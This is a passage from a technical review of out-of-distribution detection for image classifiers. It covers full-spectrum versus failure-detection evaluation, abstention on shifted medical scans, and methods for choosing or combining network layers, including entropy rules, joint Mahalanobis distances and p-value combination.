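Suppose a classifier trained to recognize dogs receives a blurred photograph of one, and a detector flags it. Whether the flag is correct depends on the evaluation. It is correct if every covariate-shifted image counts as out-of-distribution, a convention that *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces to the evaluation of the 2020 detector Generalized ODIN. In new-class detection, the flag is an error because the image belongs to a known class. In failure detection, it is an error only if the classifier still labels the dog correctly.

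Full-spectrum evaluation, which Zhang and colleagues ran alongside their standard benchmark, follows the new-class convention. It keeps the same OOD images but adds covariate-shifted images of known classes, such as damaged photographs and drawings, to the in-distribution set, so a detector that flags them gets a lower AUROC. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't mark an oddly styled dog as unknown. They add that a system usually withholds its answer on flagged inputs, so a detector that reacts to style wastes any ability the classifier has to handle new styles.

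*OpenMIBOOD* argues for measuring detection and generalisation separately. Medical training data are often scarce or restricted for privacy reasons, so a model that handles every change in imaging may not be achievable. Detecting the change can then be more useful than trying to make the model robust to it. The benchmark therefore tests how well detectors separate ordinary images from covariate-shifted ones, whereas full-spectrum evaluation puts both in the same group.

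Hong and colleagues point out that "covariate shift" covers changes with very different consequences. A classifier trained on X-rays may still work on low-contrast X-rays but will probably do much worse on CT scans, although the labels stay the same in both cases. *OpenMIBOOD* applies this distinction by counting CT scans of its MRI patients as near-OOD. Brain shrinkage, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, is harder to see on CT, so the classifier's features may no longer correspond to the same signs of disease. This grouping is close to failure detection, but it is based on how the classifier is expected to perform instead of its measured accuracy.

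Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also want detectors to catch covariate shift, because it can lead to unpredictable results. They use their theory to look for features that keep the information about whether an input is OOD and discard the rest. If a new scanner counts as OOD, such features should keep its trace in an early layer, but if it doesn't, that trace is a source of false alarms.

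Much of the dispute therefore turns on how often classifiers fail on shifted images, which is measurable.

### What full-spectrum evaluation does to the scores

On ImageNet-1K, most detectors Zhang and colleagues tested lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC under full-spectrum evaluation. The table shows three of them on the same ResNet-50. GradNorm uses gradients at the penultimate layer, and SHE measures how far an input's features are from a stored template for each class.

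| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |

None of the three uses early layers, so a detector can react to changes in appearance without them. *ImageNet-OOD* also found that all the detectors it tested responded to covariate shift.

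MOS, a detector that sorts the known classes into groups, had the smallest drop in near-OOD AUROC, from 72.85% to 66.17%. The paper's tables give no full-spectrum figures for MDS and MDSEns and leave them to an online sheet. The AUROCs of these two detectors from the second ImageNet-1K run, the one in *OpenMIBOOD*, allow a rough estimate. Assume that each group's scores are Gaussian with the same spread, and write $A_{\text{new}}$ and $A_{\text{shifted}}$ for the AUROCs of new-class and of covariate-shifted images against ordinary ones. The AUROC of new-class images against shifted ones is then

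$$A=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}})-\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}})\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. MDSEns scored 60.66% on NINCO (new objects) and 76.74% on ImageNet-C (damaged photographs of known objects), which gives $A\approx32\%$. It would usually rate a damaged photograph of a known object as stranger than a clean photograph of a new one. For MDS, with 62.38% and 70.80%, the estimate is 41%.

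The full-spectrum AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against ordinary and shifted familiar images, weighted by the number of each. With equal numbers from ImageNet and ImageNet-C, it would be about 52% for MDS and 46% for MDSEns on NINCO, compared with 62% and 61% under the standard evaluation. By this estimate, the layers that help MDSEns detect damage make it lose more than MDS under full-spectrum evaluation. The estimate assumes equal spreads, which real scores won't have, so only the direction of the result is informative.

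*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) computed a score only from early-layer features, without using the classes, to detect changes in appearance. The score was nearly perfect on a classic benchmark with handwritten digits and beat all the earlier methods. The paper describes this result as contrary to the purpose of OOD detection. The earlier methods were also nearly perfect on that benchmark, but they did far worse when shifted images of known classes counted as in-distribution.

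The classifier's low accuracy on shifted images complicates the case for full-spectrum evaluation. The ResNet-50 in the table classified 76.18% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 54.35% of the ordinary and shifted images together. Its accuracy on the shifted images alone must therefore be below 54.35%, and would be 32.5% if they made up half of the total. Full-spectrum evaluation penalises a detector for flagging these shifted images, even though the classifier gets more than 45% of them wrong. Under failure detection, nearly half or more of those flags would count as correct.

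Training the classifier on distorted copies of its images can reduce the conflict. One such method, AugMix, raised accuracy on the mixed set from 54.35% to 57.46% and SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%. This training could also make an early-layer Mahalanobis detector less sensitive to distortion if the covariance is estimated from the distorted copies, because they widen the spread of the training features.

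### Abstaining on a new scanner

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 1,000 scans, 200 of them from a new scanner, and the detector flags exactly those 200. The classifier is right on 90% of the scans from the old scanner and 85% of those from the new one. If the system abstains on flagged scans, a radiologist reads them. The second column repeats the calculation with 60% accuracy on the new scanner.

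| | New scanner at 85% | New scanner at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model answers everything | 110 | 160 |
| Errors if it abstains on the 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Errors avoided | 30 | 80 |
| Correct answers given up | 170 | 120 |
| Referrals per error avoided | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Errors avoided by referring 200 scans at random | 22 | 32 |

Abstaining raises accuracy on the remaining scans from 89% to 90% in the first case and from 84% to 90% in the second. In the first case, the perfect scanner detector avoids only eight more errors than abstaining on randomly chosen scans would.

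Whether the model should abstain depends on how much worse an error is than a referral. If radiologists always read referred scans correctly, referring a group of scans is worthwhile when an error is more than 1/(the group's error rate) times as bad as a referral. That threshold is 10 for the old scanner, and 6.7 or 2.5 for the new one at 85% or 60% accuracy. With the new scanner at 85%, a hospital should let the model answer everything if an error is less than 6.7 times as bad as a referral, and refer everything if it is more than 10 times as bad. The detector improves the decision only in the narrow range between those thresholds, where the hospital should refer only the new scanner's scans. With the new scanner at 60%, that range runs from 2.5 to 10.

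The detector's AUROC is 100% in both cases if scans from the new scanner count as OOD. If the task is instead to separate wrong answers from right ones, its AUROC is 54% in the first case and 68% in the second, where scans from the new scanner account for half of the 160 errors but only a seventh of the 840 correct answers. A hospital can't learn from the detector which case it is in, so it has to label some of the new scans. Fifty are enough to tell an accuracy of 85% from one of 60% in most samples, because the standard error of the measured accuracy is then about 5 to 7 points.

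This kind of abstention is called selective prediction, and researchers usually judge it with a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is its error rate on them. In the example, cutting coverage from 100% to 80% lowers the risk from 11% to 10% in one case and from 16% to 10% in the other. Removing inputs lowers the risk only if the model fails on them more often than on the rest. None of the layer sweeps discussed so far seems to include such a curve for each layer, so there is no direct measurement of whether an early layer's flags prevent more errors than a late layer's.

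The best indirect evidence comes from two of the medical studies. Lambert and colleagues' control group consisted of scans from another hospital that their network segmented well. On these scans, adding layers made the singular-value detector, but not the Mahalanobis score, raise many more false alarms.

In their 2024 study of rulers and annotations, Anthony and Kamnitsas also tested how well each score separated correct from incorrect predictions. Feature-based scores such as the Mahalanobis distance usually did worse at this than softmax confidence, on both ordinary and OOD images, although they were better at detecting the unfamiliar objects. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score together.

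The geometry of the score helps to explain this difference. Suppose two classes have means at (0, 0) and (4, 0), with uncorrelated channels of variance 1. Inputs at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both have a Mahalanobis score of 4. The first is halfway between the classes, so softmax gives each class a probability of 50%. The second is on the far side of its class, and softmax gives that class a probability of more than 99.9999%. Confidence therefore separates the two inputs even though their distances to the nearest class are equal. At an early layer, the score should be even less connected to the classifier's errors, because an input's position there doesn't yet determine which class the network will choose.

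### New and known classes under the same damage

Fog or a noisy camera affects everything in view, so a system may have to tell new objects from known ones when both look unusual. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades ImageNet-21K images by how far they differ from ImageNet-1K in content and in appearance (covariate shift). Detectors on a ResNet-50 did best when the difference in content was large and the difference in appearance small, though their AUROC changed little with appearance. This small effect seems to conflict with the full-spectrum results, but ImageNet-21K's photographs come from the same collection as ImageNet-1K's, so they probably vary less in appearance than a test set that includes artificially damaged images and drawings.

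*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests the harder case by applying 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to both the known and the new classes. On ImageNet, detectors such as the Mahalanobis score, which rely on statistics of the training features, fell to an AUROC of about 50%.

An example with 64 uncorrelated Gaussian channels of variance 1 shows how this can happen even when the classes remain well separated. Suppose the new class lies four standard deviations from the known class along one channel. On clean images this adds 16 to the average squared distance, and the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of about 81%. If a corruption then moves every image, known or new, by 20 standard deviations along another channel, the average rises by 400 for both classes. The gap between the averages is still 16, but the scores vary much more, because the variance of a squared distance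 grows with the size of the displacement. The AUROC drops to about 61%, and a threshold set on clean images rejects nearly everything. The centres of the two shifted classes are still four standard deviations apart, and a detector that measured only position along the line joining them would have an AUROC of 99.8%.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports that such a line also exists in real networks. When computed with knowledge of which images are new, the line gave a consistently high AUROC with and without corruption. The method estimates it from unlabelled test images. It first splits the images by softmax confidence, then averages the features of each group and refines both averages as more batches arrive. On ImageNet it beat earlier detectors by at least 9.04 points of AUROC under corruption and by 5.10 points on clean images. But the main tests use batches with equal numbers of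 new and known images that all share one corruption. A camera that rarely records anything new would give the method far fewer new images to learn from.

Late layers aren't always best for detecting new classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and LSUN scenes as the new data, Gaussian noise weakened the separation between them mainly at late layers, while defocus blur weakened it at early layers. A late layer would therefore be the wrong choice for finding new objects in noisy images, at least for this pair of datasets. Even if a detector separated the two groups perfectly, the classifier might still mislabel the known objects because the images are so damaged.

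## Choosing or combining layers without examples of the shift

A layer sweep finds the best layer by measuring how well each one detects a given shift, so it can't be run before that shift has happened. Someone setting up a detector has the training data, perhaps some held-out ID data, and any artificially distorted copies they can make of either. Some methods use the distorted data as a stand-in for the unknown shift. Others use only ID data, either to pick layers or to combine several.

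### Tuning on artificial shifts

Lee and colleagues used adversarially changed ID images as stand-ins for OOD images, with much better results for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100. The later *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses ID images that have been cut into tiles and shuffled. It chooses a block based on the ratio of feature size between the original and shuffled images. The argument is that a shuffled image can stand in for an image of an unknown class because it no longer shows an object.

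*EOOD* (2025) selects a block in a similar way, for a score based on conditional entropy. Using shuffled images, it selected the 10th block of a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10 and the 12th block of a WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. These were also the best blocks for detecting real OOD images, and neither was the last block. On CIFAR-10, the choice was the same whether the images were cut into 2 × 2, 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 tiles.

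That agreement shows that the tile size hardly matters, but the chosen block may not suit other kinds of shift when the Mahalanobis score uses pooled features. Averaging over positions discards each tile's location, so at an early layer shuffling changes the pooled vector only through the seams between tiles. In a 32 × 32 image cut into a 2 × 2 grid of tiles, a 3 × 3 filter overlaps a seam at only 12% of its positions. Shuffled images will therefore tend to favour deeper layers, where each position depends on a large part of the image. A new scanner, by contrast, can change the texture everywhere without changing the arrangement.

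Tuning on an artificial shift that poorly represents the real one can lead to a bad choice of layer. In the chest X-ray experiments of Anthony and Kamnitsas, grey squares were easiest to detect in the early layers of a ResNet18. Tuning on them and choosing the first of the four branches would have given an AUROC of 61.9% for detecting pacemakers, against 76.1% for the last branch. Two ordinary corruptions can also favour different layers, as Gaussian noise and defocus blur did in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*. It is safer to tune on several different kinds of artificial shift and choose a layer that does tolerably on all of them rather than very well on one.

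### Putting the layers on one scale

The simplest way to avoid choosing a layer is to add the scores of several layers. Wide layers have more influence on a raw sum because their scores vary more. Suppose one layer has 64 channels and another 2,048, the features are Gaussian, and the two scores vary independently. The scores' standard deviations on ID images are about 11 and 64, so the wide layer supplies 97% of the variance of the sum. The table gives approximate AUROCs for two shifts, each of which affects only one layer.

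| Shift | Affected layer alone | Raw sum | Sum of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 45 to the 64-channel score | 98% | 69% | 96% |
| Adds 200 to the 2,048-channel score | 98% | 98% | 94% |

Standardising (subtracting each layer's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation, as in the four-branch method) improves detection by 27 points on the first shift but worsens it by four on the second. Dividing each score by the number of channels, as one chest X-ray study did, equalises the means but leaves standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.03, so the narrow layer now accounts for 97% of the variance.

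The mean and standard deviation should come from ID data that was not used to fit the detector. Distances for training images are too small because the class means and covariances were computed from those same images. For a single Gaussian class with 768 channels and 2,000 training images, the training images have an average squared distance of exactly 768, with a standard deviation of about 31. New images from the same class average about 1,249, with a standard deviation of about 81. If the mean and standard deviation come from the training images, a typical new image therefore scores about 16 standard deviations above the mean. At a layer with 64 channels, it scores only 0.2 standard deviations above.

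The constant offset doesn't affect the AUROC of a sum, but the spread does. The 768-channel score varies 2.6 times as much on new images as on the training images used to standardise it, so it gets too much weight again. With 50,000 images and 512 channels, roughly the situation for CIFAR-10, the average distance of new images is only about 1% too high, so training images are good enough for standardisation. But if a class has only 100 training images in 768 channels and the software uses a pseudo-inverse, each of those images scores exactly 99, so their standard deviation is zero and the scores can't be standardised.

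Standardising doesn't identify the useful layers, so layers that don't respond to a shift still dilute the signal from one that does, as in the combination of 42 energies.

### Learning the normal pattern of scores

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* replaces the sum with an anomaly detector that learns from ID texts how the scores of different layers usually go together. The procedure has four steps:

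1. Run every training text and the new text through the encoder and keep the features of every layer.
2. Compute a score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, for each layer and each class. With 12 layers and 50 classes, a text gets a table of 600 numbers.
3. For each class, train an anomaly detector on the lists of layer scores from that class's training texts, and apply it to the new text's list for the class. This leaves one number per class.
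4. Take the smallest of these numbers and compare it with a threshold. A familiar text should look normal for at least one class.

The most consistent choice for the third step was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at a random score from a randomly chosen layer and counts the splits needed to separate each point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits. Each split falls between the smallest and largest scores at its layer, so multiplying one layer's scores by a constant doesn't change the result, and wide layers have no built-in advantage.

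With Mahalanobis scores, the isolation forest raised AUROC by two points over the last layer and lowered FPR@95 from 25% to 19%. The other four learned aggregators did worse than the last layer, with AUROCs between 81% and 90%, so picking one of the five at random would more likely have hurt than helped. All five still beat a plain average. The best pairing in the study combined cosine similarity with a measure of how central a point is, and reached an AUROC of 99%. But choosing the best of 15 pairings after seeing the test results uses OOD data.

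Two properties of the method could cause trouble. It trains on the scores of the training texts, which are too low for the reason given above, particularly because the study uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. An isolation forest also doesn't account for how far outside the normal range a score lies, so a text that slightly exceeds the highest training score at some layer gets the same result as one that exceeds it a hundredfold. If only one layer out of 12 responds, most of the random splits are on other layers and the signal is weak. The study cautions against trusting the tool blindly, since it can reject texts that the classifier would have handled well.

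### Entropy of the ID scores

*Mysteries of the Deep* selects layers using only the distribution of scores on unlabelled ID images. For each candidate set of layers, Meza De la Jara and colleagues average the layers' scores for every image, sort the averages into a histogram with $B$ bins, and compute its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. The entropy is low when most images fall into a few bins. They keep the set with the lowest entropy, always include the final layer, and allow at most five layers. For a CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-1K as ID data, this lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.3% to 30.7%.

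The reasoning is that tightly bunched ID scores leave more room for OOD scores to stand out. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the histogram doesn't show where OOD scores fall. For example, a layer that gives every input the same score has an entropy of zero but an AUROC of 50%. In experiments with many layer sets for two CLIP models, lower entropy went with a lower FPR@95. However, layers picked at random did about as well on average as those chosen by entropy, though with high variance. The best sets also depended on the ID data. The 50 best for ImageNet and the 50 best for Pascal-VOC, a smaller set of object photographs, had only four in common.

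The number of bins turned out to matter too. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found stable results between 16 and 128 bins and worse ones outside that range. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, published in September 2026, repeated the test on brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 ID images and between 4 and 64 bins. The choice of bin count moved the AUROC by up to 19.3 points. The proposed repair is to compute the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and average the five values. These are the AUROCs for two medical image–text models, with near-OOD and far-OOD data from *OpenMIBOOD*:

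| Images and model | Final layer | Selection with 16 bins | Selection with five bin counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, near-OOD, UniMedCLIP | 50.5% | 29.1% | 54.6% |
| Tissue, near-OOD, BioMedCLIP | 52.7% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| Tissue, far-OOD, UniMedCLIP | 84.3% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Tissue, far-OOD, BioMedCLIP | 46.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Brain, near-OOD, UniMedCLIP | 55.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Brain, near-OOD, BioMedCLIP | 90.4% | 50.0% | 97.3% |
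| Brain, far-OOD, UniMedCLIP | 8.6% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Brain, far-OOD, BioMedCLIP | 49.0% | 60.7% | 100.0% |

The repair helps in six of the eight rows and clearly improves on a single bin count, but it doesn't make the method safe. On tissue slides with BioMedCLIP, the repaired method chose layers that ranked the near-OOD images as more familiar than the ID images. The final layer alone would have been 16 points better, and nothing in the ID data indicated the problem.

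The paper attributes the instability to small ID datasets, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Meza De la Jara and colleagues saw no such problem on Pascal-VOC with 906 ID images. The number of candidates may also contribute. A vision transformer with 12 layers has 232 sets of up to four layers that include the last one, and picking the lowest of 232 noisy entropies tends to select sets whose value is low by chance. Outliers are another possible cause. If the bins run from the lowest score to the highest, one extreme image can stretch the range until nearly all the others share a bin, which sharply lowers the entropy even though the other scores haven't changed.

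All of these results use confidence scores, and neither paper applies the histogram rule to Mahalanobis distances. For those, the rule would at least need standardised scores, since a wide layer's distances are more spread out to begin with.

### Entropy of the features, and one distance for two layers

Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, do use the Mahalanobis score, and compute an entropy from the features instead of from the scores. They divide every feature vector by its length, as Müller and Hein do, and estimate the shared within-class covariance at each layer. If $\bar\lambda_i$ is the fraction of the variance that lies along the $i$-th direction, the layer's entropy and its entropy density are

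$$H_\ell=-\sum_i\bar\lambda_i\ln\bar\lambda_i,\qquad \rho_\ell=\frac{H_\ell}{M_\ell},$$

with $M_\ell$ the number of channels. $H_\ell$ is 6.64 if the variance is spread evenly over 768 directions and 4.61 if it is spread evenly over 100. They keep the penultimate layer and add the layer at which the density falls most from the layer before, taking this as a sign that the network is compressing its features sharply there.

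The detector then joins the feature vectors from the two chosen layers end to end and computes one Mahalanobis score, using a covariance matrix for the combined vector. This can catch inputs that a sum of per-layer scores misses. Suppose a channel at the early layer and a channel at the late layer each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An image could be one standard deviation above the mean on the first channel and one below on the second, like input Q in the two-channel example at the start. Scoring the channels separately and adding the results gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is ordinary, but the joint distance is 20.

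Hossain and colleagues compared this detector with the normalised Mahalanobis score at the penultimate layer, using a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others.

| ID data | OOD images | Penultimate layer | Two layers jointly | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 89.3% | 97.0% | 7.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | Places | 85.8% | 87.1% | 1.3 |
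| ImageNet-1K | SUN | 88.9% | 89.6% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | 98.8% | 98.4% | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-LT | ImageNet-C | 74.9% | 84.4% | 9.5 |
| ImageNet-LT | ImageNet-R | 87.2% | 88.8% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-LT | NINCO | 90.4% | 91.3% | 1.0 |

The large gains are on textures and damaged photographs, as in the sparse-feature sweep of a ViT-B/16, though the detector here is a Mahalanobis score. Normalising the features evidently doesn't remove the benefit of using an earlier layer on these images.

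Part of the gain comes from a better covariance estimate. Hossain and colleagues use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix and so raises the smallest variances. On ImageNet-C, adding the second layer with an ordinary pseudo-inverse raised the AUROC only from 74.9% to 76.1%, but with shrinkage it reached 84.4%. In a separate test, AUROC rose sharply from one layer to two, dropped with a third, and then rose again. The second layer seems to help, but anyone using the method should also use shrinkage.

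The selection rule is harder to defend than the joint distance. The density is the entropy divided by the number of channels, but the maximum entropy grows only with the logarithm of that number. In a network whose stages have 96, 192, 384 and 768 channels, the density would fall by 0.020, 0.012 and 0.007 from stage to stage even if the features were evenly spread at every stage. The rule would then pick the first widening, whatever the features represent. This problem disappears in a vision transformer, where all blocks have the same width. Even there, the layer just after a compression may not be the one to keep, because in the tunnel-effect experiments the last layer before the compression had the most information about unfamiliar classes.

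A joint distance isn't clearly better than a sum of layer scores either. X-Mahalanobis, which adds weighted layer scores and also fine-tunes the classifier on ID data, had a higher average AUROC on ImageNet-1K in the same comparison, 94.3% against 92.2% for the joint distance. A joint distance also needs more data. Two layers of a ViT-B give a vector of 1,536 numbers. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images are enough for that, but some medical datasets have only about 1,500 images.

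### Separate detectors and their thresholds

Keeping a separate detector at each depth, like the four branches on chest X-rays, avoids choosing weights but multiplies the false alarms. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, give the formula for $m$ independent detectors that each reject a fraction $\alpha$ of ID inputs:

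$$1-(1-\alpha)^m .$$

If four detectors, one per layer, each reject 5% of ID inputs independently of one another, together they reject 18.5%. The total would be 5% if they always rejected the same inputs, and it can never exceed 20%, the sum of the four rates. Setting each detector to reject 1.25% therefore keeps the total at or below 5% however the layers are related.

The lower rate reduces sensitivity. In the next table, the scores are independent and normally distributed, and a shift raises one layer's score by two standard deviations.

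| Number of detectors | False alarms at 5% each | Rate per detector for at most 5% in total | Shifted inputs caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the layer that responds) | 5% | 5% | 64% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.5% | 53% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.25% | 43% |
| 12 | 46% | 0.42% | 29% |

Using a detector at every block of a vision transformer would catch fewer than half as many of these inputs as using a single detector at the right block. Using two detectors keeps most of the single detector's sensitivity.

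Setting thresholds for low rates also requires more held-out data. With 1,000 held-out ID images, the threshold for a rate of 1.25% depends on the 12 or 13 highest scores, and the true rate can easily be 0.9% or 1.6%. The threshold for a rate of 0.42% depends on about four scores.

A more flexible version turns each layer's score into a p-value, the share of held-out ID inputs that score at least as high. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig et al., 2021) adds one to both the count and the total to keep the p-value above zero, so the smallest possible value with $n$ held-out inputs is $1/(n+1)$. With only 50 held-out inputs per class, no p-value can fall below 0.0196, so a detector with a rejection threshold of 1.25% will never reject anything. That threshold requires at least 79 held-out inputs per class.

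P-values put all layers on the same scale, whatever their width, and statisticians have several rules for combining them. The table shows the combined p-values from five rules for two inputs, each scored at four layers. The detector rejects an input if its combined p-value is 0.05 or less.

| Rule | One layer at 0.01, three at 0.5 | All four layers at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest value times four | 0.04 | 0.32 |
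| Simes: smallest of $4p_{(i)}/i$, with the p-values in rising order | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Cauchy: average after a transformation that stretches small values | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Fisher: $-2\sum\ln p_i$, compared with a chi-squared distribution | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Twice the mean | 0.76 | 0.16 |

Haroush and colleagues point out that Fisher's rule adds up weak evidence from many layers, while the Simes rule is sensitive to strong evidence from one. Fisher therefore suits mild damage that disturbs the whole network, and Simes suits a shift that appears at a single depth. Adding layers that don't respond to the shift reduces the power of both. The rule that Li and colleagues call Benjamini–Hochberg makes the same decisions as Simes.

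*p-DkNN* (2022), a detector based on nearest neighbours at several layers, combines the layers' p-values by taking twice their mean, because this is valid however the layers depend on each other. But with four layers, the p-values must add up to no more than 0.1 to reject at the 5% level, so one layer can't trigger a rejection on its own, however extreme its score.

Fisher's rule has the opposite weakness. Its chi-squared distribution assumes that layers are independent, but neighbouring layers of a network are far from independent. If the four layers always gave the same p-value, Fisher's rule would reject any ID input with a p-value below 0.144, and the false-alarm rate would be 14% instead of the intended 5%. Haroush and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold for the combined value on held-out ID data. This works for any of the five rules, however the layers depend on each other.

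For their benchmark, they used training images to estimate the ID distributions behind all the p-values, so that the results could be compared with earlier work. This breaks the guarantee, because the network has already learned from those images, but they found no meaningful change when they repeated the experiment with held-out data. Combining layers improved accuracy by 50% on average over single-layer versions of their detector. Li and colleagues found Fisher's rule best overall. With a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average FPR@95 from 24.09% for the last layer to 7.47%. Both benchmarks include resized LSUN photographs, which Zhang and colleagues dropped because of their obvious artefacts, so early layers may help less on cleaner data.

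Neither study combines p-values from Mahalanobis scores. Haroush and colleagues start with a separate p-value for each channel. This ignores correlations between channels, so it would miss an input like Q, whose channels are unusual only in combination. Computing a Mahalanobis score at each layer and using p-values only to combine the layers would fix that.

### A procedure

No method above reliably finds the oracle layer, and a selection rule can pick a layer that performs worse than the default. The following steps therefore keep the default layer and add one other.

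1. **List the shifts you expect.** For a hospital these might be a new scanner, a changed staining or exposure protocol, implants, and diseases missing from the training data. Strike out any that the classifier handles well, since a detector for them would mostly produce unnecessary referrals.

2. **Set aside ID data that the network hasn't trained on.** Divide it by patient, slide or video, not by image, because images from one source resemble each other. Use one part to set thresholds and the other to check them.

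3. **Find a stand-in for each shift.** Noise, blur and compression can represent poor image quality. If the data come from several scanners, leave one out of training. For new classes, leave out a class or use a related public dataset, and prepare its images exactly as you prepared the training images, so that the detector can't rely on traces of resizing.

4. **Compute the score at every block for every stand-in,** at mild as well as severe levels. Use shrinkage for the covariance and try the features with and without normalisation.

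5. **Keep the penultimate layer and one earlier layer.** Choose the earlier one for the stand-ins that the penultimate layer detects poorly, and judge it by its worst result. If block 4 reaches 95%, 90% and 70% on three stand-ins and block 8 reaches 85%, 84% and 80%, take block 8, although its average is lower.

6. **Set each threshold to reject 2.5% of the held-out ID data,** then measure how many inputs the two detectors reject together. If they often reject the same inputs, the total will be below 5%, and you can loosen both thresholds until it reaches 5%. Confirm the figure on the second part of the held-out data.

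7. **Record the alarms of each detector separately once the system is running.** With 1,000 scans a week and a 5% rate, expect about 50 alarms, give or take 7. A week with 80 is a reason to look. If the extra alarms come mainly from the earlier layer, the images have probably changed, so label about 50 of the new scans and compare the classifier's accuracy with its usual level. If the accuracy has held up, add the new scans to the data behind that layer's means and covariance. The alarms will then fall, and the detector will also become less sensitive to similar changes that do cause errors.
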